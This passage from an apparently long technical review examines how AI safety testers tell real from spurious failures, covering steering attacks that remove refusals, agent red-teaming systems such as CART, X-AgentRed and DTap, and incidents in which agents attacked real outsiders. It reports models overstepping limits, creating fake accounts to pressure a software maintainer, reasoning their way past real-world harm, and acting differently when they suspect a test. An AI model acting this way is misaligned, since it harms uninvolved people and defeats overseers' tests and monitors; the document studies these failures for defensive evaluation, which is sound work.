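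Gu and colleagues call these perturbations minor, but their formula gives each one the same mean and standard deviation as the activations it changes, so it is as large as those activations. Matching these statistics keeps the model's output coherent, but the resulting activations may be ones that no prompt could produce. The experiments are good evidence that refusals depend on internal values that can be disturbed, but weaker evidence that a slight disturbance is enough to affect them.

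As a remedy, they trained models with perturbations in the most vulnerable layers, which made the models more robust to held-out examples of the same attack while preserving their general abilities. But robustness to one kind of perturbation may not extend to another, as Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found with Llama 2 7B, an open language model, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*.

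They compared the standard chat model with two further-trained versions, one trained with latent adversarial training and the other with perturbed word embeddings. For each model, they calculated the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed that component from the activations. The version trained with perturbed embeddings still refused 38% of requests, the standard model 20%, and the version with latent adversarial training 17%. The difference between the last two figures is within the margin of error.

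Latent adversarial training had also concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests, with two directions accounting for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the standard model. This may explain why the component calculated from the latent adversarially trained model was the most effective at undoing refusals in all three models. That model was somewhat more robust to components taken from the other two, but Abbas and colleagues consider the improvement inconclusive.

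### Activations that no prompt can produce

None of these experiments settles whether a prompt could cause the same failure. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, a prompt almost never reproduces the steered activations exactly.

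A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one point in the continuous space of activations at a given position, so a random shift has zero probability of landing on one of these points. In practice, steering uses shifts calculated from the model's own activations, so they might systematically land on such a point. Mishra and colleagues rule this out for the most common way of calculating the shifts, except for sets of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of leading to. Even a shift designed to match a prompt at one position almost surely fails to match it at the next.

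If concretization requires an input that reproduces the steered activation exactly, every failure found by steering would then be spurious. This definition is too strict, because an activation that nearly matches the steered one might cause the same behaviour, and the theorem does not exclude near matches. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 almost surely differs from every number with ten decimal places, but one of those numbers is always within a ten-billionth of it.

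The experiments provide some evidence against the existence of prompts that reproduce steered activations. An algorithm recovered prompts from ordinary activations in three small models, but with steered activations it found no close match even for the first token. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced the model's unsteered response. The algorithm searches only prompts of the same length as the original, so a longer one might come closer.

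A prompt can also cause the same failure through different activations. When Mishra and colleagues put many examples of compliance before a harmful request, the model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They also used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple attack that controls only the text.

| Model | Complied without an attack | With the text attack | With steering |
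|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Steering correctly indicated that the ordinary model's refusals were fragile, even though no prompt reproduces the steered activations. On the other model, steering still worked but the text attack failed. A model that is weak under steering can therefore resist a particular text attack, though another text attack might have succeeded.

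*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard components of language models can produce any output from some input. Each of these components adds a correction to its input. It calculates the correction from a rescaled copy of the input, which keeps the correction within fixed bounds. For example, suppose the input and output are single numbers, the correction always lies between −5 and 5, and the target output is 100. An input of 95 gives at most 100 and an input of 105 gives at least 100, so some input from 95 to 105 gives exactly 100.

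The two theorems are compatible because they allow different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem covers inputs that can take any numerical value, whereas a prompt must be made of tokens from a fixed list. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a prompt can cause every failure, and it gives no efficient way to find the inputs it does cover. Whether an activation is reachable depends on what the tester, or an attacker, can change.

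### Features that no search could activate

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective way to look for unreachable activations. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers try to match each feature to a recognisable concept. If no input could turn on a feature, a tester could exclude from the search all the activations that would turn it on.

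In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tried to turn selected features on or off by replacing or adding one token. They usually succeeded, and in one group of tests they turned off about 90% of the chosen features. But they consistently failed to turn on the features with the lowest activation on the original text. They suspect that most of these are dead features, which no input activates.

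The search does not prove that the features that stayed off are dead. A feature might respond only to a whole sentence on an unusual subject, which no single-token change would create. The search was also short, and the researchers expect more computing power to make it more effective. In other tests, they chose features that were already active on a second text, so they knew that some input could activate them. They did not know this about the features that stayed off.

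A tester who excluded these features from the search might therefore discard a real failure, as with the Riemann hypothesis description in 2019. Even a proof that a feature is dead would rule out only the activations that turn it on. A prompt could still have the same effect as a harmful perturbation that leaves the feature at zero.

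## Red-teaming language model agents in simulated services

A language model agent acts through tools, which are functions that let it read a calendar, send a message or issue a refund. The harm it can do depends on both the prompt and how the services behind those tools respond. Mistakes on live services could affect real customers, so red teams usually test agents on simulated ones. An agent may then cause harm only because a simulated service accepts a request that the real one would reject, which makes the failure spurious.

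Two red-teaming systems, CART from September 2026 and X-AgentRed from October 2026, use the result of each test to choose later tests. This feedback resembles refinement, but most of it changes the tests rather than the simulated services.

### Letting each test guide the next

Many automated red teams replay a fixed list of prompts, so a failure in one test doesn't affect the rest. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work among three roles, which different language models can fill. A Challenger writes a test, the Target responds, and a Judge decides whether the response is a failure.

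CART sorts its tests into 12 risk categories, such as permission creep, in which an agent takes on more authority than its task needs. After testing each category once, it usually chooses the next one by Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide a limited budget between promising options and uncertain ones. For a category with n tests and f failures, CART draws a random number from the distribution

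Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with six failures in ten tests has an average draw of 0.58, while one with no failures in 20 tests has an average of 0.05. A category with a single clean test averages 0.33, but its draws vary widely, so CART still returns to it from time to time. The Challenger also sees recent tests and must vary features such as the setting or the language, which keeps it from repeating one successful test with small changes.

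In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 found no failures. A weakness appeared in round 13, and 58 of the last 87 rounds went to the two weakest categories.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude was always the Challenger and Gemini the Judge. As a baseline, they sent existing test cases to each target unchanged and used the same Judge. CART produced a higher failure rate than the baseline for every target that had one. On established benchmarks of harmful requests, for example, GLM-5.2's failure rate was 15 percentage points higher with CART. The gap was widest in the agent tests, which drew on 3,254 cases and ran for 3,200 rounds. In those tests, the unchanged cases produced almost no failures, while CART found many for every target.

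The baseline lacks both the Challenger's rewriting and the feedback from earlier rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributes. A separate experiment suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on which model writes the tests. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, Zhang and colleagues tried all 49 pairings of seven Challengers and seven Judges. The average failure rate was 58% with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger and 13% with Gemini. The choice of Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation between pairings and the choice of Judge for 6%, though each pairing ran only once.

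CART's failure rates also depend on how it divides its tests among categories. Suppose a model fails half of the tests in one category and none in another. Splitting the tests evenly gives a failure rate of 25%, but putting 90% of them in the first category gives 45%. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that their results do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

When the target is an agent, CART gives it mock tools for files, email, databases and similar services. The tools record each call and return a fixed reply without touching any real system. Automatic flags mark dangerous calls, and the Judge must count any flagged run as a failure. Fixed replies are repeatable and take few resources, but they may not reflect what the agent has already done. If the agent cancels a meeting and then reads the calendar again, the meeting may still be there.

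### Tracing harm through a graph of tools

X-AgentRed looks for harm that arises when an agent carries out an innocent request across several services. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to resolve a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent discloses private information through a combination of routine steps. It collects the customer's address, purchases and refunds, then posts them in a channel that an outside collections company can read.

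*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of 914 tools from 30 simulated services to find such combinations. A language model reads each tool's description and lists its preconditions, effects and potential harms. For example, a tool that shares a document needs an existing document and permission to change its settings. It gives someone access, which is harmful if that person should not see the document. The graph has an edge from one tool to another if the model judges that an effect of the first can meet a precondition of the second, as when creating a document makes it possible to share one. The graph has 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of all ordered pairs of tools.

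X-AgentRed then creates and runs its tests as follows:

1. Choose a type of harm and a tool that could cause it, and follow randomly chosen edges backwards. In reverse, this gives a path of tools that ends in the potential harm.
2. Turn the path into a scenario, with an innocent request and initial data for each service.
3. Run the target agent on the request, without telling it about the path or the harm. If no harm occurs, send follow-up messages until it does or the limit on turns is reached.
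4. If the path caused harm, replace some of the less important tools with their neighbours in the graph. If the agent got stuck, correct the preconditions of the blocked step and rebuild the steps before it.

In one case, an agent reporting on a company's funds got stuck because a database query lacked a required object. X-AgentRed added steps, including logging in and finding the data source. The agent could then finish the task, and it posted details of the funds in a channel with 214 members.

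In the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 designed the scenarios, wrote the simulated services' responses and was one of the four target models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the results. A run counted as harmful only if both judges agreed that harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user's requests were innocent. Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios per target and compared X-AgentRed with two earlier systems, STAC, which combines harmless-looking tool calls into harmful chains, and TRACE, which divides a harmful task into smaller ones.

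| Target | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| All four | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% |

In total, X-AgentRed found 192 harmful scenarios, STAC 105 and TRACE 27. Jung and colleagues report that X-AgentRed's rate was 10.36 times TRACE's, but that figure is the average of four ratios, including one for which TRACE found only one harmful scenario. The ratio of the totals is 7.1. X-AgentRed also used 41.5% of the available tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. However, the comparison did not control for effort, and X-AgentRed's runs were much longer, averaging 23.2 tool calls against 7.8 for STAC and 3.3 for TRACE.

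Much of the advantage over STAC seems to come from the graph itself. Randomly chosen paths caused harm in 18.0% of scenarios, compared with 10.5% for STAC. Replacing tools in successful paths gave a rate of 27.7%. Repairing blocked paths gave 15.5%, which is useful because none of those paths had previously caused harm. The overall rate fluctuated as feedback accumulated. Averaged over the four targets, it was 16.5% in the first cycle of 50 scenarios, then 24.0%, 16.0%, 19.0% and 20.5%.

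### What the feedback corrects

The two systems correspond to different parts of CEGAR:

| Part of the loop | CART's agent tests | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Mock tools with fixed replies | Graph of tools |
| Abstract counterexample | Run that the Judge marks as a failure | Path through the graph to a potential harm |
| Check | No test on a more accurate system | Run in the simulated services |
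| Refinement | Failure counts and past tests, which change only the search | Corrected preconditions and rebuilt paths |

X-AgentRed comes closer to CEGAR because it checks a rough model against a more detailed one. A path through the graph may be impossible to follow, since an edge requires only that one of a tool's preconditions be met, and the tool may have others. The simulated run then shows which step is blocked, much as the circuit method finds the group where a false path fails. X-AgentRed uses this information to construct a path that works, rather than to remove the false one as CEGAR does.

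The language model may overlook an edge that a real failure needs, so the graph is not an over-approximation. A scenario may end safely because a precondition is unmet or because the agent behaves well. Vinzent and colleagues' verifier refines its abstraction in both cases, but X-AgentRed corrects its graph only when it identifies an unmet precondition.

CART and X-AgentRed refine their search, but they also change the contents of the simulated world from test to test. CART's Challenger can place new text in a document or email, and X-AgentRed writes new initial data for each scenario. X-AgentRed's graph is also a partial model of the services, and feedback makes it more accurate.

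But X-AgentRed corrects the graph by comparing it with the simulator. If the simulated calendar wrongly requires an end time for every event, X-AgentRed will add that false precondition to its graph. Nothing corrects the simulator, and Jung and colleagues ran each configuration once in a fixed simulated ecosystem. The claim is correct about the simulated services' rules, but neither system tests those rules against a real service.

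Jung and colleagues read all 192 harmful runs and found no sign that the system had exploited flaws in the judging. For CART, six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run on a text-only target and agreed with the original pass or fail in 98.9% of reviews. These checks can show whether a judge misread a transcript, but not whether a real service would have produced the same responses.

That risk is considerable when a language model writes the responses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 31.2% for this kind of simulation, based on a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues. X-AgentRed may have a quite different rate because it uses a newer model and requires two judges to agree.

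The user is simulated too, which matters because X-AgentRed depends heavily on follow-up messages. Both judges found evidence of harm in the agent's opening turn in 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the full runs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulated ones made agents look more successful at ordinary tasks. Simulated users in red teaming may be unrealistic in other ways, so a faithful copy of the services would not remove every spurious failure.

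### Building more faithful services

Building better simulations before testing begins can also reduce spurious failures. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recreates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Google Calendar and PayPal. Each has its own database and program code, so its responses do not depend on a language model's predictions. The tools have the same names, descriptions, inputs and output formats as the official versions, or as widely used community versions where no official one exists.

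Testers can reset each service to any saved state, and the same calls from that state produce the same results. Code inspects the final state to decide whether an attack succeeded. In one test, an unauthorised payment counts as a successful attack only if the specified amount left the account and went to the wrong recipient. This check is stricter than asking a model to judge the transcript, because an agent may report an action that never took effect.

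Building the platform and its benchmark of 6,682 tasks took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months and cost $120,000 in language model fees.

Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between agents by developing them against one agent, which ran on GPT-5.1, and trying them unchanged on eight other combinations of model and agent software. The attacks succeeded in 17.7% to 55.7% of cases when a third party had planted them in material that the agent used, and in 26.9% to 59.6% when the user was the attacker. The agents refused almost all of the same harmful goals when the researchers stated them plainly, so the attacks exploit weaknesses that many agents share.

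However, all eight agents faced the same simulated services, so an error in one service could help an attack succeed against every agent. Chen and colleagues rely on the close match between the simulated and real interfaces to argue that the attacks would transfer. Identical tool descriptions help, but a simulated refund tool can still apply different limits from the real one.

More faithful services may also reveal failures that simpler ones miss. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that agents consistently show higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. Simulated services can therefore raise false alarms and miss real failures, like the fitted surrogates used for cars and satellites.

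DTap has its own red-teaming agent, which revises an attack when it fails. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) instead asked the target why an attack had failed, then had the same model write the next attack in a separate session. This raised the attack success rate from 57.3% to 63.2% on four of DTap's 14 domains. When the target wrote the next attack in its own session, the rate fell to 46.2%, partly because it often refused.

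Kang and colleagues' method revises an attack each time it fails and resets the services to the same initial state after every attempt. The search ends when an attack succeeds. CEGAR's refinement starts at that point, by checking whether a failure found in the model could also happen in the real system.

### A loop that would also correct the simulator

The following hypothetical design adds the missing check and uses the result to correct the simulated service. It needs a staging copy, a version of the real service that runs the same code on test data and moves no money. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) already proposes moving selected agent tests from a simulator to staging copies, as a step towards testing in real workflows.

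Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer paid €30 for a lamp that arrived broken and asks for the money back. The requirement is that the shop never refunds more than €30 for the lamp. In the simulator, the agent requests a refund and receives the status "pending". It takes this to mean the refund failed and requests another. The simulator accepts both, so the customer receives €60 and the run breaks the requirement.

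The tester loads the same order into the staging copy and replays the agent's recorded calls one by one. Doing this before rerunning the agent separates simulator errors from changes in the agent's behaviour, since the agent might choose different actions on a second run.

| Agent's call | Simulator | Staging copy |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | One lamp, €30 paid | One lamp, €30 paid |
| Refund €30 | Pending | Pending |
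| Refund €30 | Pending | Rejected, nothing left to refund |
| **Total refunded** | **€60** | **€30** |

The tester compares the responses, ignoring details such as reference numbers that would differ anyway, and finds the first difference at the third call. The tester then lets the agent continue on the staging copy from that point, in case it causes the same harm another way. One such run may not be enough, because the agent's choices can vary. If the agent never refunds too much, the failure is spurious under this requirement. The tester should still record the repeated request, because the agent made a mistake and only the service's limit prevented the loss.

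*MCP-Persona* (2026) made this kind of comparison between 14 simulated tools and the originals in the workplace application Lark. It used 50 real interactions, half of them unsuccessful, and started from the same state each time. Simulated tools built from recorded behaviour matched the real responses far better than ones built from documentation alone, which tended to return generic errors instead of the service's specific ones. In the refund example, the missing error caused the false failure.

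A tester could also classify the difference. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides such gaps into four kinds: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes, and how its success is scored. The real service does not pay out more than it received, so this difference is in how the environment changes, and rewording the simulator's messages would not fix it.

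**Correct the simulator.** A tempting correction is to reject any second refund on the same order. This removes the false failure, but it could hide a real one. If the customer had bought the lamp together with a €50 chair, the shop would have received €80, and the real service might accept two refunds of €30. A better rule uses the condition

refunds so far + new refund ≤ amount paid.

This condition serves as a predicate in CEGAR, separating the states in which the service accepts a refund from those in which it does not. Before adding the new rule to the simulator, the tester would check it against recorded responses from the staging copy, including some for orders with several items.

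The correction would be most reliable as program code. If a language model writes the service's responses, the tester could add the correction to the model's instructions, but the model might not always follow it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators by comparing each step with an answer computed by a program, and a tester could use the same method to check whether a correction works.

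The search runs again with the corrected rule, and the simulator now rejects the second refund on the €30 order. The search may then try the €80 order, where the agent again refunds the lamp twice. If the staging copy also accepts both refunds, the failure is real for the agent and the service together, and the developers can fix it before the service overpays a customer.

This design makes sense only if the staging copy is too slow, too costly or too hard to reset to be used for the whole search. Otherwise the team should test there directly, which is close to what DTap does with its own copies. The loop would share a weakness with ARIsTEO, because it checks only the failures that the simulator produces. If the simulator wrongly rejected every refund above €50, the search would miss an agent that refunds a €70 chair twice. To catch such errors, the tester would also have to replay some runs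 that looked safe.

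## Deciding whether a failure is real

In the refund example, testers can use a staging copy to check whether the shop could really pay twice. Testers of language model agents often have no such copy, because the agents' surroundings include other people and the open internet. An agent may also act differently when its surroundings look artificial, so even a perfect copy of every service would leave some doubt. In July 2026, a failure happened on live systems, and researchers then tried to reproduce it in simulation.

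The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Mythos 5's cyber safeguards were off.

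This failure had already happened, so the open question was why. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it did this only because it lacked information, clearer information should prevent a repeat.

### Replaying the incident with changes

When an agent's run grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

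They also made up to 16 further edits to the summary. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. They ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked evidence, the attacks should have become rarer as the evidence grew. Its attack rate did not change, and it continued in all 25 replays with 16 edits. (The researchers counted preparing or attempting a harmful action as continuing, as well as completing one.)

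To test whether the model could draw the right conclusion from the evidence, the researchers asked it direct questions instead of letting it continue the task. After about four edits on average, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The model could therefore reach the right conclusion when asked, but it still attacked when it resumed the task.

Another possibility was that the model thought the exercise allowed the attack. The researchers added a section to the summary saying that the accounts belonged to real outsiders and that the model must not attack them. Attacks fell to 3 in 25 replays. With so few replays, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly reduced attacks far more than the evidence had. In practice, such an instruction would usually come from the user or the operator, and the model might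 give it more weight than it would in a summary.

The simulator could also have given Mythos 5 new reasons to think that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers questioned it after every turn, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. They then had another model review the results of Mythos 5's actions. The results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, showed nothing either way in six and supported a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit but call their evidence indirect.

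### Three agents with different reasons

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four earlier incidents with the opposite set-up. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. When the company replayed three of the incidents in detail, the same kind of change affected models differently.

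Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software repository. Researchers replayed the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, altering the preceding output to include clearer signs of either a real system or a simulated one. When the signs pointed to a real system, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays whichever signs it saw. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

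A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It engaged the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when it was shown a business record that the company was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read pages, which was harmless. A firmer note in the user's turn cut it to zero. A tester who varied only the signs of realism would have missed the effect of these notices.

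The third agent, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real.

### When behaviour depends on belief

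An agent's next step depends partly on what it has read, including any signs that its surroundings are artificial. When testers look for a real run that matches a failure, they therefore have to treat those signs as part of the state. A failure in a simulator has a real match if some situation outside the simulator would lead the agent to the same conclusion and the same harmful action, even if the conclusion is false there. ("Belief" here means only what the agent's reasoning treats as true.)

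An agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not make a failure spurious. Agents in both sets of incidents described real systems as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed awareness of a simulation in internal deployment traffic. They advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its environment isn't real.

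Even when a failure is real, the rate measured in the simulator may be badly wrong. Suppose an agent mistakes 0.76% of its real tasks for simulations, misbehaves in half of those, and never misbehaves otherwise. It then fails in 0.38% of real tasks. In a simulator that it recognises every time, it fails in 50% of tasks, more than a hundred times the real rate.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also fail less often. Evaluation awareness, the belief that someone is checking its conduct, may make the agent more careful. Researchers distinguish this from simulation awareness, the belief that its surroundings are not real, which may make harm seem acceptable.

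Both beliefs make it harder to interpret a larger test by Järviniemi and colleagues, which placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2%. The newer Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, but Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that the results of its actions were fabricated. Compared with how the models would behave in real situations, Astra's rate may therefore be too high and the newer Claude models' rates too low. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined in its recent models and suspects that changes in training caused this. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the lower attack rates come from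 better alignment or from greater awareness of being tested.

An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it believes. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. By September, the company regretted relying so heavily on the models' statements. When Mythos 5 saw each result from its incident in isolation, it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident its reasoning clearly identified such signs at only about 1% of its actions.

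### Confirmed, refuted or undetermined

Circuit verification needs only two verdicts on a counterexample, real or spurious. For agents, a third is necessary:

- **Confirmed:** the failure has occurred in the real system, or in a copy that testers have compared with the real system on every response the failure depends on.
- **Refuted:** testers can show why the failure cannot occur in the real system, for example because the real service rejects one of the steps.
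- **Undetermined:** testers have neither.

A solver can refute a suspected failure of a small neural policy by proving that no run matching it can occur in the environment. For a language model agent, testers can sometimes show that a particular sequence of actions is impossible, as with the second refund on the €30 order, but they can seldom rule out every other way the agent could cause the same harm. A failure may still be real even if testers cannot reproduce it or construct an input that triggers it.

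Under these definitions, Mythos 5's attack on the software project is confirmed, because it happened. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the 100 challenges are confirmed only as breaches of the simulated task's instructions, because the targets were out of scope whether or not they existed. Whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out such attacks on the real internet is undetermined.

Clean results can also be inconclusive. GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in 500 runs, but its stated reasons for stopping were mainly practical obstacles, so it might go further where the attack is easier. In another 2026 evaluation, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by two Claude models to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness changed the models' behavior.

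### Four causes of false alarms

A false alarm can come from the simulated world, the choices attributed to the agent, the agent's reaction to the test, or the judgement of the result. Each source needs a different correction, and correcting the wrong one can hide a real failure.

| Cause | Example | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible environment | A simulated shop pays a refund that the real one rejects | Correct the simulator's rule |
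| Decision the policy would not make | A replay starts from another model's actions | Let the tested agent make its own choices from the start |
| Reaction to signs of a test | The agent attacks because the replies look fabricated | Remove or vary the signs, and group runs by what the agent concluded |
| Mistaken judge or requirement | The judge counts an action that the user had allowed | Rewrite the requirement or correct the judge, then judge the same runs again |

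**Impossible environments.** In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) measured how often simulated laboratories give wrong results by replaying requests whose real results were known. A language model given only the task description gave results that differed from the real ones on 41% of requests. The rate fell to 14% when the model could also read the laboratory's raw materials, and to 2% for an agent that could also search the files and run calculations.

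Wan and Zhu discard a run if a reading contradicts physics or an earlier observation in a way that affects the score. A red team could use a similar rule to set aside runs in which, for example, a cancelled meeting reappears in the calendar. The rule would catch only contradictions within the simulation, so it would miss a consistent error such as a shop that always pays too much.

A reported failure may be false because it depends on decisions the policy would not make. Vinzent and colleagues' verifier can produce such failures. Replays of language model agents can too, because they may start from a history the tested agent did not write. Anthropic gave newer models the transcripts of the original incidents and sampled a single turn at each decision point. Opus 5 held back in every replay of Mythos 5's transcript and almost never in replays of the research model's transcript. Anthropic warns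 that such results may not show how a model would act if it had made the earlier choices itself.

Testers can check whether a failure is real by running the agent from the beginning to see whether it ever reaches the dangerous point. A real failure may be rare, so a few runs that don't reach that point do not rule it out.

**Reactions to signs of a test.** Testers can make a simulation more convincing, but they can't remove every sign that it is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Testers can instead treat the agent's conclusion about its surroundings as a predicate, group the runs by that conclusion, and report a separate failure rate for each group. They then need to estimate how often the agent draws each conclusion in real use, as in the calculation with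 0.76%. The groups will be imperfect, since an agent may not write down what it suspects.

**Mistaken judges and requirements.** Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs in Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, but delivered malicious code in only 1% of runs in the AISI challenges. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic also counted faking an identity and deceiving a person, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver the code. The scenarios differed too, so both figures could be correct.

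The wording of a question can matter as much. In the AISI replays, six of seven models often continued an attack after saying, in answer to a separate question, that it would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Judges can also dismiss a real failure. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when it saw the same actions without the reasoning. Red teams should therefore have a judge assess the actions separately from the agent's explanation, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human verdicts. Judging stored transcripts again takes little effort, so it makes sense to do this before rebuilding the simulator.

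### What thirty clean replays can rule out

Suppose a tester finds a failure once, replays the situation 30 times and never sees it again. If the true failure rate is p and the replays are independent, the chance of 30 clean replays is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

Thirty replays without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 replays without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

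The research model's decision to stop its attack is a useful check on this reasoning, because it certainly happened once and recurred in 5.5% of replays. At that rate, a tester who ran 30 independent replays would have about an 18% chance of never seeing it, and might then have concluded that the original stop was a recording error.

The calculation also assumes that the replays recreate the conditions of the failure. Thirty replays from one summary provide little evidence about the same agent with a different history. If the simulator omits whatever caused the failure, even 2,995 replays without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in the real system.

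### The cost of discarding a real failure

A red team with many reported failures needs a quick way to sort them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 reported failures are real, and a check passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| False | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **140** | **860** | **1,000** |

Only 45 of the 140 candidates that pass the check are real failures, or 32%. The check is fairly accurate, but it wrongly passes a tenth of the false candidates, and there are so many of these that the 95 it passes outnumber the real failures. If only 0.5% of the candidates were real, 4% of those that passed would be real.

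A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of real failures to 81% among those that pass both, provided its errors were independent of the first check's. It would also wrongly reject another four or five real failures. If both checks used the same faulty simulator, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would help much less.

Deleting the rejected candidates would discard five real failures, a tenth of all those the search found, even though more than 99% of the candidates are false. Suppose a careful review takes one unit of effort per candidate, and each undiscovered failure in a released agent does harm equivalent to 1,000 units. Reviewing all 860 rejected candidates then takes 860 units, while missing the five real failures does harm equivalent to 5,000. The review is worthwhile if it can find even one of them.

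Rare failures are the easiest to discard by mistake. A failure that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 97% chance of not appearing in 30 replays, but it would occur about 1,000 times over a million runs in deployment.

Dismissing a real failure as a false alarm does more harm if the tester also changes the simulator to remove it, because the change can keep every later search from finding the failure. Testers should change the simulator only when they have found a specific way it differs from the real system. If they can't tell whether a candidate failure is real, they can save its starting state and the agent's actions, then replay it when a more accurate copy of the service becomes available.

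## Choosing what to abstract

Testers who correct a simulated refund service are refining a model of the agent's environment. They could instead simplify the policy's network, group the states of the agent and its surroundings, describe whole classes of inputs, or search the network's internal activations. The choice affects how much a search proves when it finds no failures and how much testers can learn from a false alarm.

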